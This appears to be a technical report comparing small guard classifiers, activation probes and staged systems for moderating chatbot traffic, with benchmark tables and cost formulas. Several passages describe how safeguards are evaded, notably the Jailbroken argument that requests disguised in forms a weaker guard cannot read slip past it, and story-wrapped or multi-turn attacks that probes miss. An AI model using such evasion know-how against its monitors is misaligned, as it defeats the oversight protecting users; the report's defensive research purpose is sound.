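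A small classifier can still outperform a larger model when the rules stay the same. The best small guard in Islam and Surdeanu's comparison scored 82.2 on ToxicChat, above the 79.3 and 79.9 of the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its model.

### When rules interact

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a whole policy to a conversation and list every rule the conversation breaks. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies average 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions and averages 29 rules. The hardest policies also have exceptions and conditions, but they state their rules in invented terms that the policy defines.

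The table shows the share of conversations in which a model's list matched the correct one, averaged over four matching standards that range from near to exact. For the last column, the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions or definitions.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms | Average, whole policy | Average, one rule at a time |
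| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 | 52.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 44.5 |
| FlexGuard, 8 billion | – | – | – | – | 27.6 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | – | – | – | – | 6.5 |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost stops working when it has to read the whole policy and the rules have exceptions. The 120-billion-parameter version comes within about 3 points of GPT-5.5 when it is asked about one rule at a time, so most of its difficulty seems to be in finding and combining the relevant rules. Splitting up the policy might also help small guards, but it requires running the guard 16 to 33 times per conversation, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule. The smallest guards in the test have 8 billion parameters.

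This scoring is stricter than many services need. An operator who only wants to block bad replies needs to know whether a reply breaks any rule, and a guard could get that right while missing several of the rules the reply breaks.

On two other policy benchmarks, UniGuard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, came close to GPT-5.2 on one and fell far behind it on the other. It scored 74.9 on DynaBench, against 76.9 for GPT-5.2, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules concern style, such as a ban on emojis, so the test resembles ordinary instruction-following more than safety. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether behaviour complies with a stated policy, UniGuard scored 64.8, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 and a specialised 4-billion-parameter guard scored 87.6. Training data explains some of the gap, since adding examples with explicit policies improved UniGuard mainly on this benchmark.

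Some mid-sized guards also enforce written policies. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter version beat every existing guard in its comparison, even when it didn't write out its reasoning.

### Encoders that take labels as input

Encoders such as GLiGuard and GLiNER Guard read their labels as part of the input, so an operator could in principle add a label such as "posts about cheating in the game".

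GLiNER Guard can accept new labels without being able to apply them accurately. Minko and colleagues tested three versions on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 categories, none of which appeared in its safety training. The two compact versions were right 1% and 8% of the time, while random guessing would score about 1%. The third version, Omni, reached 59%, compared with 70% for the GLiNER2 model it was trained from and 78% for GPT-4o. Safety training had apparently reduced Omni's general ability. Omni is still the only plausible choice of the three for an operator who wants to add categories.

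Even Omni can't process a long policy, because its window holds only 384 tokens. Conversations and policies in *SafePyramid* together average between 1,600 and 4,300 tokens. A short label also can't state a policy's exceptions.

A classifier with a longer context window can take the rules themselves as input. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a 2-billion-parameter decoder. The classifier processes the rules and the proposed action in one pass, then compares its internal summary of them with the wording of each possible label. Its safety accuracy was 93.7%. A model of the same size that generates its verdict as text scored 93.4% and took almost nine times as long.

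Hu and colleagues also tested whether the classifier follows changes to the rules. Without changing the model, they edited rules about, for example, who may receive a document or how long a company may keep data. The edit changed the correct answer in 30 cases and left it the same in 30 others. The model's "compliant" or "violation" output was right both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 changed cases, and made no errors in the unchanged ones. Its "safe" or "unsafe" output followed all 30 changes but got 6 of the unchanged cases wrong, flagging data retention that the rules allowed. So a mid-sized classifier can follow simple edits without writing any reasoning, though its two outputs sometimes contradict each other.

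An operator can also train a new small guard for each policy. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates synthetic examples from a task description and has several language models debate whether each label is correct. Mazza and Levi report that small language models fine-tuned on these examples beat proprietary models and dedicated guards on a range of custom policies. This approach suits a policy that rarely changes, since each revision may need new data and retraining.

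### Harms that only an expert would recognise

A question about a laboratory technique may be routine or dangerous depending on details that only a biologist would notice. The wording may not show which it is, so a guard model needs some of a biologist's knowledge to tell.

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, with a threshold low enough to miss little, and a larger reasoning model to judge what they find. This suggests that a small model can recognise the subject, but it doesn't show whether one could make the final judgement. OpenAI recommends reasoning models for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle poorly, but also says that a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks.

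Jev-Guard's results on software show that a model can score well on an easy test without expertise. It correctly classified 96.9% of individual functions as vulnerable or safe, but only about 2% of them seem to have been vulnerable, so calling every function safe would have scored about 98%. On pairs of functions, where half appear to be vulnerable, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues didn't test a larger model on the same pairs, so the result doesn't show whether more parameters would help.

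### Does a guard have to be as capable as the model it protects?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give a general reason to doubt that a small guard can protect a much more capable model:

1. A large language model learns from its training data to interpret many unusual forms of text.
2. A less capable safety mechanism can't interpret some of those forms.
3. An attacker can therefore present a harmful request in a form that the guarded model understands and the safety mechanism doesn't.

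Some researchers conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call "safety-capability parity". Under a strict reading, even guards with 8 billion parameters would fall short, because the most capable chatbots can interpret inputs that those guards can't.

Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which relied on their own training to refuse harmful prompts, not on a separate guard. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, which shows that a model can understand forms of text that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't close this gap by itself and may widen it. The breadth of a guard's training may therefore matter as much as its size.

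A guard could flag any text it can't read but, like Feng and colleagues' detectors for unfamiliar text, it would raise false alarms on harmless material, such as text in rare languages, specialist notation or odd file formats. If the guard couldn't read 2% of a service's harmless traffic, blocking that 2% would add about 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate, which is twice the limit for an operator who tolerates 1%.

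The guard also has to flag input it can't read, and GuardChain's confident misses show that it may give such input a low harm score instead. Training can help. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard with a penalty for high confidence on a case when its verdicts on other forms of that case were unreliable. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6 to 10 points, compared with 40 to 49 for the guard they started from. But when they accepted only its confident verdicts, 22% to 27% of cases were left for a person or a stronger model to review.

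Another option is to check the chatbot's replies as well. Even if a user disguises a request, the harm may be obvious when the chatbot answers in plain language. But the user can also ask for a reply in a form that the guard can't read, and the operator would then have to block unreadable replies too. Checking replies also adds false alarms. If a prompt guard and a reply guard each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and their errors are independent, the service blocks about 2% of them. In languages other than English, this defence would also rely on the task where GLiNER Guard is weakest.

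### Where small guards stand on each task

The marks below are based only on benchmark scores. None of the comparisons requires guards to meet a strict false-positive rate or tests them against an adaptive attacker. Scores are F1 unless labelled otherwise in the table.

| Task | Mark | Best small result | Best larger result | How firm is the comparison? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English prompts | Parity | GLiGuard, 87.7 | PolyGuard-Qwen, 89.4 | Fairly firm for average scores, though GLiNER Guard trails by more |
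| English replies | Narrow gap | GLiGuard, 82.7 | Qwen3Guard, 84.1 | Moderate, because individual tests disagree widely |
| Multilingual prompts | Clear gap | GLiNER Guard Omni, 71.7 | YuFeng-XGuard, 85.8 | Only Minko and colleagues, with different training languages |
| Multilingual replies | Clear gap | GLiNER Guard Omni, 58.9 | YuFeng-XGuard, 79.2 | Same limits as for multilingual prompts |
| Long and multi-turn conversations | Untested | None | Nvidia's guard, 99.0% recall | Kim tested only guards with 8 billion parameters |
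| Written policies, simple rules | Narrow gap | UniGuard, 74.9 | GPT-5.2, 76.9 | Weak, because many of the rules concern style |
| Written policies, compliance of behaviour | Clear gap | UniGuard, 64.8 | PolicyGuard, 87.6 | Moderate, because the larger guard is a specialist in this task |
| Written policies, interacting rules | Untested | None | GPT-5.5, 54.2% rule matching | Zhang and colleagues tested no guard below 8 billion parameters |
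| Harms that need expert knowledge | Untested | None | None | OpenAI's division of work is the main evidence |

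## Does size matter when the classifier reads the guarded model's own activations?

When a classifier reads the guarded model's activations, its own size matters much less than the size of the guarded model. A probe with a few thousand weights can do as well as a dedicated guard that needs many times more computation, because the guarded model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text.

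### How a probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each list has 3,584 numbers. The simplest kind of probe turns these numbers into a verdict as follows:

1. The developer chooses one layer, and the software copies that layer's activations for each token.
2. It multiplies every number in a token's list by a learned weight and adds up the products, which gives one score per token.
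3. It averages the scores over all the tokens.
4. It adds a learned constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
5. If that number is above the operator's threshold, the service blocks the prompt.

Developers train the probe's weights and constant on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and leave the guarded model unchanged. The guarded model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation.

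The averaging in step 3 can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 harmless ones score 0.1 each and 10 consecutive harmful ones score 0.9 each. The average is 0.108, barely higher than the 0.1 for a completely harmless prompt. A moving average avoids this problem. After each token, the software adds half of that token's score to half of the previous running value, and the probe uses the highest value reached, which in this example is almost 0.9.

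### Probes against dedicated classifiers

Anthropic has protected its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models trained to spot dangerous requests. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the guarded model's own activations could be used to detect such requests at lower cost.

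The researchers trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that hired attackers had used successfully against Claude. The researchers scored each classifier by its recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which is close to what an operator needs to know. For comparison, they trained four dedicated classifiers that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the guarded model.

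The moving-average probe performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it uses about 0.1% of the guarded model's computation, but the figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The simple averaging probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier, so how a probe combines its token scores matters a lot.

They also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer to answer "harmful" or "not", at an illustrative cost of 4.25%. It performed about as well as the 25% classifier. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

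We can't tell from these percentages how many parameters a comparable stand-alone guard would have. If the guarded model had, for example, 100 billion parameters, the probe would fall between dedicated classifiers with roughly 2 billion and 9 billion. So even the "small" classifiers in this comparison might be mid-sized or large guards.

On held-out examples of the training data, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss, a measure of prediction error, than fully trained models with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a larger underlying model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that larger guards did better on unseen failures.

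Cunningham and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks. Their prompts came from attackers who were targeting other defences and knew nothing about the probes. A probe could be weaker than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it depends on the model the attacker is manipulating. The study also covers only prompts and one kind of harm, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might have improved the smaller dedicated classifiers.

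### Public tests that are too easy

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Washington and Anthropic, measures how a probe's accuracy depends on the guarded model's size and the number of labelled examples. The researchers first looked at public safety datasets and found them unsuitable.

They trained probes on 26 of these datasets, including ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, using the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and report detailed results for 14. With 32 labelled examples, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 7 of the 14. With the largest number of labels used for each dataset, they scored between 0.898 and 1.000. A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words scored between 0.70 and 1.00.

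When a probe needs only 32 training examples to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on a test, better models have little room to show an advantage. This may partly explain why small and large guards get similar scores on public tests. But such a test isn't completely solved, because the probe still misranks one in ten pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and may catch few harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

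To make harder tests, the researchers built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. One request, for example, asks how people get cash out of an account that "they do not own", while its harmless twin asks about an account that "they jointly own". The six tasks are:

- telling true statements from false ones
- spotting when an assistant agrees with a user's false claim
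- judging whether a text breaks a given policy clause
- telling harmful requests from harmless ones
- making that judgement when a jailbreak surrounds or disguises the request
- making it when the request sits inside an injected document, such as an e-mail or a tool's output

In the last two tasks, the same jailbreak or document surrounds both members of each pair, so a probe has to classify the request inside it and can't succeed by recognising the attack.

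The researchers trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They tested each probe on 36,000 further examples. Their main probe reads every layer at every token, a design they took from Constitutional Classifiers++, a later Anthropic defence. They also tested a simpler probe that reads one layer at only the last token.

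### How the error falls as the guarded model grows

The researchers define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe has an error of 0. With a million labels, the error follows this law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the guarded model's size in billions of parameters, A is the predicted error at 1 billion, and α sets how fast the error falls as the model grows. For the Qwen2.5 family on true and false statements, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. This gives:

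- 0.5 billion parameters: 0.15 × 0.5^(−0.22) ≈ 0.175
- 72 billion parameters: 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) ≈ 0.06

The measured errors were 0.18 and 0.056. Doubling the size of the guarded model cuts the error by about 14%, so halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

The exponent α varies considerably between tasks. The table gives results for the probe that reads every layer, on Qwen2.5 models. The last three columns show roughly how many labels the probe needed to reduce its error to 0.10, and a dash means a million labels were not enough.

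| Task | α | Error multiplies by, per doubling | Labels, 0.5 billion | Labels, 7 billion | Labels, 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 0.41 | 0.75 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with false claims | 0.41 | 0.75 | – | 3,000 | 780 |
| True and false statements | 0.22 | 0.86 | – | – | 2,900 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.21 | 0.87 | – | – | 20,000 |
| Prompt injections | 0.19 | 0.88 | – | 8,200 | 1,300 |
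| Policy violations | 0.16 | 0.89 | – | 220,000 | 88,000 |

On plain harmful requests, the task closest to ordinary moderation, even the smallest model can reach an error of 0.10, but it needs over 4,000 times as many labels as the largest. When a jailbreak surrounds largely the same requests, the 7-billion-parameter model never reaches that error. Noisy labels may explain the slow improvement on policy violations, since that dataset mixes human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models.

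The family of the guarded model also matters. On true and false statements, doubling a model's size cuts the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family and 21% in Google's Gemma 4, but by only 11% in OLMo 3 and 7% in Mistral's Ministral 3. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, roughly the same as the measured error for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A better-trained guarded model can therefore make up for a large difference in size.

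Some of these slopes are uncertain, because OLMo 3 comes in only two suitable sizes and Ministral 3 in three. Fitting the law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models gave α values from −0.08 to 0.57. The direction of the effect is much more certain, since the fitted error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family.

### How many labels does a probe need?

A second law describes what happens when there are fewer labels. For the same probe:

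E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels and B is a constant, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on true and false statements. With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error possible with a guarded model of that size.

For a guarded model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the calculation is:

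1. The lowest error is E(7) = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098.
2. D√N is 10,000 × √7, or about 26,500.
3. The remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 26,500), or about 0.114.
4. The predicted error is 0.098 + (0.5 − 0.098) × 0.114, or about 0.144.

The predicted error is 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.103 with 100,000. Beyond that, more labels hardly help, and only a different guarded model could lower the error much further.

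Because D is multiplied by √N, larger models need fewer labels to approach their lowest error. In the measurements, the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240. Needing fewer labels could help a developer who discovers a new kind of attack and has only a few hundred examples of it.

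The formula is approximate. It predicts that the 7-billion-parameter model would need fewer than 9,000 labels to bring the error down to 0.15, but the measured number was about 16,000. Across the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements for this task, the typical deviation from the formula was 0.03 and the largest was 0.115.

The researchers also used the laws to decide whether a larger model or more labels would reduce the error at lower cost, which they defined as parameters in billions times labels. In one case, they fitted the laws to Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, then set a target error of 0.13. According to the fit, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 14,900 labels, at a cost of about 113,000, and the 14-billion-parameter model would need 7,230, at a cost of about 107,000. The fit therefore favoured the larger model, as did the measurements.

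The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 of 45 cases where the measured costs differed at least twofold. But an operator normally chooses the guarded model for the quality of its answers and must accept whatever probe accuracy comes with it. The cost measure also leaves out the price of labels, which may be the largest expense if experts have to write them.

The laws may be more useful to a developer who is about to release a larger model. Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next model's lowest error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest of those smaller models.

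### Would a larger probe help?

Larger guarded models have longer lists of activations, so their probes have more weights. A last-token probe has 896 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 and 8,192 on the largest. These extra weights could in principle explain the lower error.

That explanation seems unlikely. On 13 models, the researchers replaced the last-token probe's weighted sum with a small neural network, up to 256 units wide. Even with a million labels, the widest version changed the average AUROC by only −0.001. Using a more complex probe on the same guarded model brought no benefit.

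With a million labels on true and false statements, the probe that reads every layer beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. With only 32 labels, the last-token probe did better, by as much as 0.28 on the largest model. A developer with few labels should probably start with the simpler last-token probe.

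Three features of the experiments limit how far these laws apply to a deployed service:

- The main experiments used base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. A check on the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 found lower errors at every size and a similar α, but only for the last-token probe on true and false statements.
- The law uses AUROC, whereas an operator needs high recall at a low false-positive rate. The researchers refitted the laws to the share of harmful items missed at a 1% false-positive rate, and the fit was about as close.
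- The jailbreak tests use new requests but the same pool of 261 jailbreaks as the training data. The laws therefore don't predict how a probe would handle unfamiliar attacks, and Fomin's probes lost 8 points or more of AUROC on datasets held out of training.

### The missing comparison with stand-alone guards

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* doesn't establish a minimum size for stand-alone guards, because it includes none fine-tuned on these datasets. A probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model can only use information already in the model's activations. Fine-tuning can adjust all the parameters of a stand-alone encoder such as LeanGuard, so the encoder may learn to represent distinctions that the original model didn't. Training small encoders on the same minimal pairs would show whether they make fewer errors than probes on models of 7 billion parameters or more.

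Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran a smaller comparison of this kind in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the guarded model. They built a stand-alone guard with 25 million parameters by shrinking the guarded model's design, distilling the original model into the smaller network and fine-tuning the result. They then added connections to a network of the same design so that it also received the guarded model's activations at every layer.

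The table shows AUROC on four tasks. The hallucination task tests whether a classifier can detect made-up content in summaries.

| Classifier | Extra computation | Hate speech | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone guard, 25 million parameters | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Simple probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
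| Network with access to activations | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Stand-alone guard, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Access to the activations helped enormously with detecting hallucinations but only modestly with harmful prompts and replies, where the simple probe did no better than the tiny stand-alone guard. Detecting a made-up claim requires comparing a summary with its source, which a 25-million-parameter model seems unable to do. Recognising a harmful request is apparently much easier, at least on these public tests. The abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version reports relative gains of up to 53% over stand-alone guards of similar size, but the largest gain in the table is about 44%, so the figures have probably changed since.

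These results aren't evidence against stand-alone guards with a few hundred million parameters. On WildGuardMix, scores changed little between 86 million and 7 billion parameters but were lower for smaller guards, so a 25-million-parameter guard doesn't represent small guards well. The large guard may not represent large ones well either, because Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best training settings for it on harmful prompts and replies. They avoid claiming that their method is superior.

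Their more elaborate networks, which read every layer and learn to combine them, did better than the simple probe. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger probes don't help, because the larger probes in that experiment still read one token at one layer.

### Sharing parameters without sharing computation

Samsung's *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) gives a chatbot a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that modify the model's existing ones. The model answers users as before when the adapter is off, and a separate output layer classifies the text when it is on. The same model can therefore serve as both chatbot and guard, which is useful on a phone with little memory.

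On ToxicChat, LoRA-Guard's adapters added 3.4 to 4.5 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for a separate Llama Guard. Elesedy and colleagues describe this as a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in overhead, but they count only parameters. The adapter changes the activations throughout the model, so the guard can't reuse those the chatbot has already computed and, as Krishna and colleagues point out, has to run the whole model again. LoRA-Guard therefore saves memory but needs about as much computation as a separate guard the size of the chatbot.

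The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an F1 of 0.83 on ToxicChat. ToxicChat-T5-large, a stand-alone guard with about 0.74 billion parameters, scored 0.82 after training on the same dataset. On this test, building the classifier on a model about eleven times larger brought no clear advantage over a small guard trained on suitable data.

The researchers also tested each adapter on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Their score summarises precision at different levels of recall, with 1 being perfect. Adapters trained on ToxicChat scored 0.79 to 0.81 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, only slightly below those trained on that dataset. Adapters trained on OpenAI's dataset scored between 0.19 and 0.39 on ToxicChat, compared with around 0.9 for those trained on ToxicChat. The OpenAI dataset has only 1,680 prompts and no replies, whereas ToxicChat includes replies and jailbreaks. A large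 underlying model didn't make up for these gaps in the training data.

### Very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that ordinary probes can fail almost completely when prompts are much longer than those in the training data. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. To test long prompts, they surrounded a short request with entire code repositories, and the harmless prompts in these tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

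The probe they selected for further experiments works as follows:

1. A small neural network transforms the activations at each token.
2. The probe gives each token a score and a weight that reflects how relevant the token seems.
3. It computes the weighted average score in every window of 10 consecutive tokens.
4. It uses the highest of those averages as the score for the whole prompt.

A short harmful passage can therefore raise the score no matter how much harmless code surrounds it. The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The last column combines errors on nine tests, including short prompts and jailbreaks, and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

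| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Same design, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, with windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
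| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Using only the highest score at any single token can cause too many false alarms. One probe that did this caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a higher combined error than both Gemini Flash and Pro, so their results don't support the claim in one caption that they achieve better performance than language models. The same caption puts the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models'. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which fits better because the margins of error are wide. The probe did beat Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models, but the researchers had only prompted that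 model and hadn't trained it for the task.

The selected probe was much weaker against attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26% of them. It also missed 42% of prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked a harmful request into a story, compared with 21% for Flash. These stories were not tuned against the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google nevertheless drew on this work when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

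### Who can use the guarded model's activations?

Probes have an advantage against the attack that Wei and colleagues described, in which a user disguises a request in a form that the guarded model can understand but a weaker guard can't. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, so it has access to at least some of the model's interpretation of the request. It still has to learn which activation patterns indicate harm, and the missed stories in the Gemini tests show that the model can understand a request without the probe flagging it.

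All these methods need access to the guarded model's internals. The model's developer has that access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own computers. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally receives only its text, so it can't add a probe unless the provider offers one. It can still use a stand-alone guard, which needs only the text.

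A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. When the developer releases a new version, the activations change and someone has to retrain the probe. An operator with a stand-alone guard can keep it when switching chatbots, or use it for several at once.

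## How do staged systems pass hard cases from small models to large ones?

A staged system runs a small model on every text and a larger model only on the texts the small one flags. The small model has to catch nearly all the harmful texts, but it can raise many false alarms, because each one adds some computation instead of blocking a user. Anthropic and OpenAI both protect their chatbots this way.

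Staged systems are older than language models. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones. Its first layer used little computation to quickly reject most regions that contained no object, and it passed ambiguous regions to layers that needed more.

### The cost rule and the recall rule

Suppose the first stage costs C1 per text, the second costs C2, and the first passes on a share f of all texts. Every text incurs the first cost and a share f also incurs the second, so the average cost per text is:

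C = C1 + f × C2

A staged system costs less than running the second stage on every text as long as C1 is less than (1 − f) × C2, where C1 and C2 are the costs per text of the first and second stages and f is the fraction of texts the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, for example, it has to pass on fewer than two thirds of the texts.

The second rule is that the system's recall can't exceed the share of harmful texts that the first stage passes on, because the second stage never receives the texts that the first has cleared. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful texts and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all harmful texts.

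That calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If the second stage would catch 90% of all harmful texts on its own, the system's recall could be anywhere between 85%, if the two stages never miss the same text, and 90%, if the second misses every text that the first misses. A staged system of this kind therefore never has higher recall than its second stage alone. It also never raises more false alarms, because the second stage has to confirm every alarm.

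The two invented guards from the start of this report show how the rules interact. They were tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and differed only in how they scored the harmful ones. In the table, each guard is a first stage that costs a tenth as much as the second stage. The last two columns are for guard A.

| Passes on scores of | Highest possible recall, guard A | Highest possible recall, guard B | Harmless prompts passed on | All prompts passed on | Cost, if second stage alone = 100 |
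| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.9% | 15.9 |
| 0.5 or more | 80% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 22.5 |
| 0.1 or more | 95% | 95% | 20% | 27.5% | 37.5 |

Guard A catches five times as many harmful prompts as guard B when each works alone with a 1% false-positive limit, but the two are equally good as first stages with a threshold of 0.1. Harmful prompts are rare in live traffic, so the share of prompts passed to the larger model is close to the first stage's false-positive rate, and the operator pays mostly to re-examine harmless text.

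### Passing on uncertain cases

Some first stages can also block a text outright and pass on only uncertain cases. The system's recall then can't exceed the share of harmful texts that the first stage blocks or passes on.

Minko and colleagues tested this approach on PolyGuard, the multilingual test where their small encoders were weakest. They used the verdict of the 147-million-parameter GLiNER Guard when its confidence met a threshold, and otherwise passed the text to the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. The table shows F1 at two thresholds.

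| System | Prompts passed on | F1, prompts | Replies passed on | F1, replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiNER Guard alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 48.5 |
| Staged, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Staged, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Sending 43% of prompts to the large guard closed 57% of the gap between the two models. Choosing those prompts at random would have closed roughly 43% of it, so using the encoder's confidence to choose them helped only a little. Even at the stricter setting, which ran the large guard on most of the texts, the staged system scored below that guard by almost 5 points on prompts and 9 on replies. An operator with mostly English traffic could probably send a smaller share of texts to the large guard.

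A confidence score can't identify cases where the first stage is confidently wrong, which is how GuardChain let most unfamiliar attacks through. Majhi and colleagues justified combining their models partly by showing that only 23% of the errors from a word-frequency classifier and Mamba overlapped. But Mamba can correct the classifier's errors only on prompts that are passed to it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar design with a 0.8-billion-parameter decoder, small enough to check every request. A larger model from the same family judges the cases the small one marks as uncertain, and people review any that remain unclear.

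### Training a router

A developer can train a separate classifier, called a router, to predict when a larger guard would do better, rather than rely on the small guard's confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeRoute* for the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. The smaller version is already mid-sized by the definitions used here.

One of their examples is a question about how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The smaller guard flagged the exchange as harmful and the larger one correctly passed it. The method works as follows:

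1. Run both guards on a set of labelled prompts and replies.
2. Mark an example as hard if the smaller guard is wrong and the larger one is right. Mark everything else as easy, including examples that both get wrong.
3. Because hard examples are rare, have a language model paraphrase each example seven times, and label the paraphrases in the same way.
4. Train a small neural network to predict these marks from the smaller guard's activations in its last layer, at the last token.
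5. In use, run the smaller guard on everything. If the router's score is above a threshold, run the larger guard too and use its verdict.

The router is a probe on the small guard's activations, so it adds little computation. Because it doesn't read the guarded model's activations, an operator can use it with any chatbot.

On WildGuardMix, the smaller guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the larger one 0.705. A perfect router would have reached 0.810 while using the larger guard's verdict on 5.09% of the examples. The combination can beat the larger guard because the smaller one is right about some examples the larger one gets wrong.

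The 0.810 is the score of an "oracle" that runs both guards on every input and uses the correct label, not SafeRoute's own score. Lee and colleagues describe the trained router's results as comparable to the larger guard's, with less delay than the other methods they tried.

They also prove a bound on how far a real router can fall short of the oracle:

R(router) ≤ R(oracle) + M × √p

R is the average prediction loss, p is the probability that the router makes the wrong choice, and M measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. If the router is wrong 4% of the time, the added term is 0.2 × M. As p approaches zero, the router's average loss approaches the oracle's.

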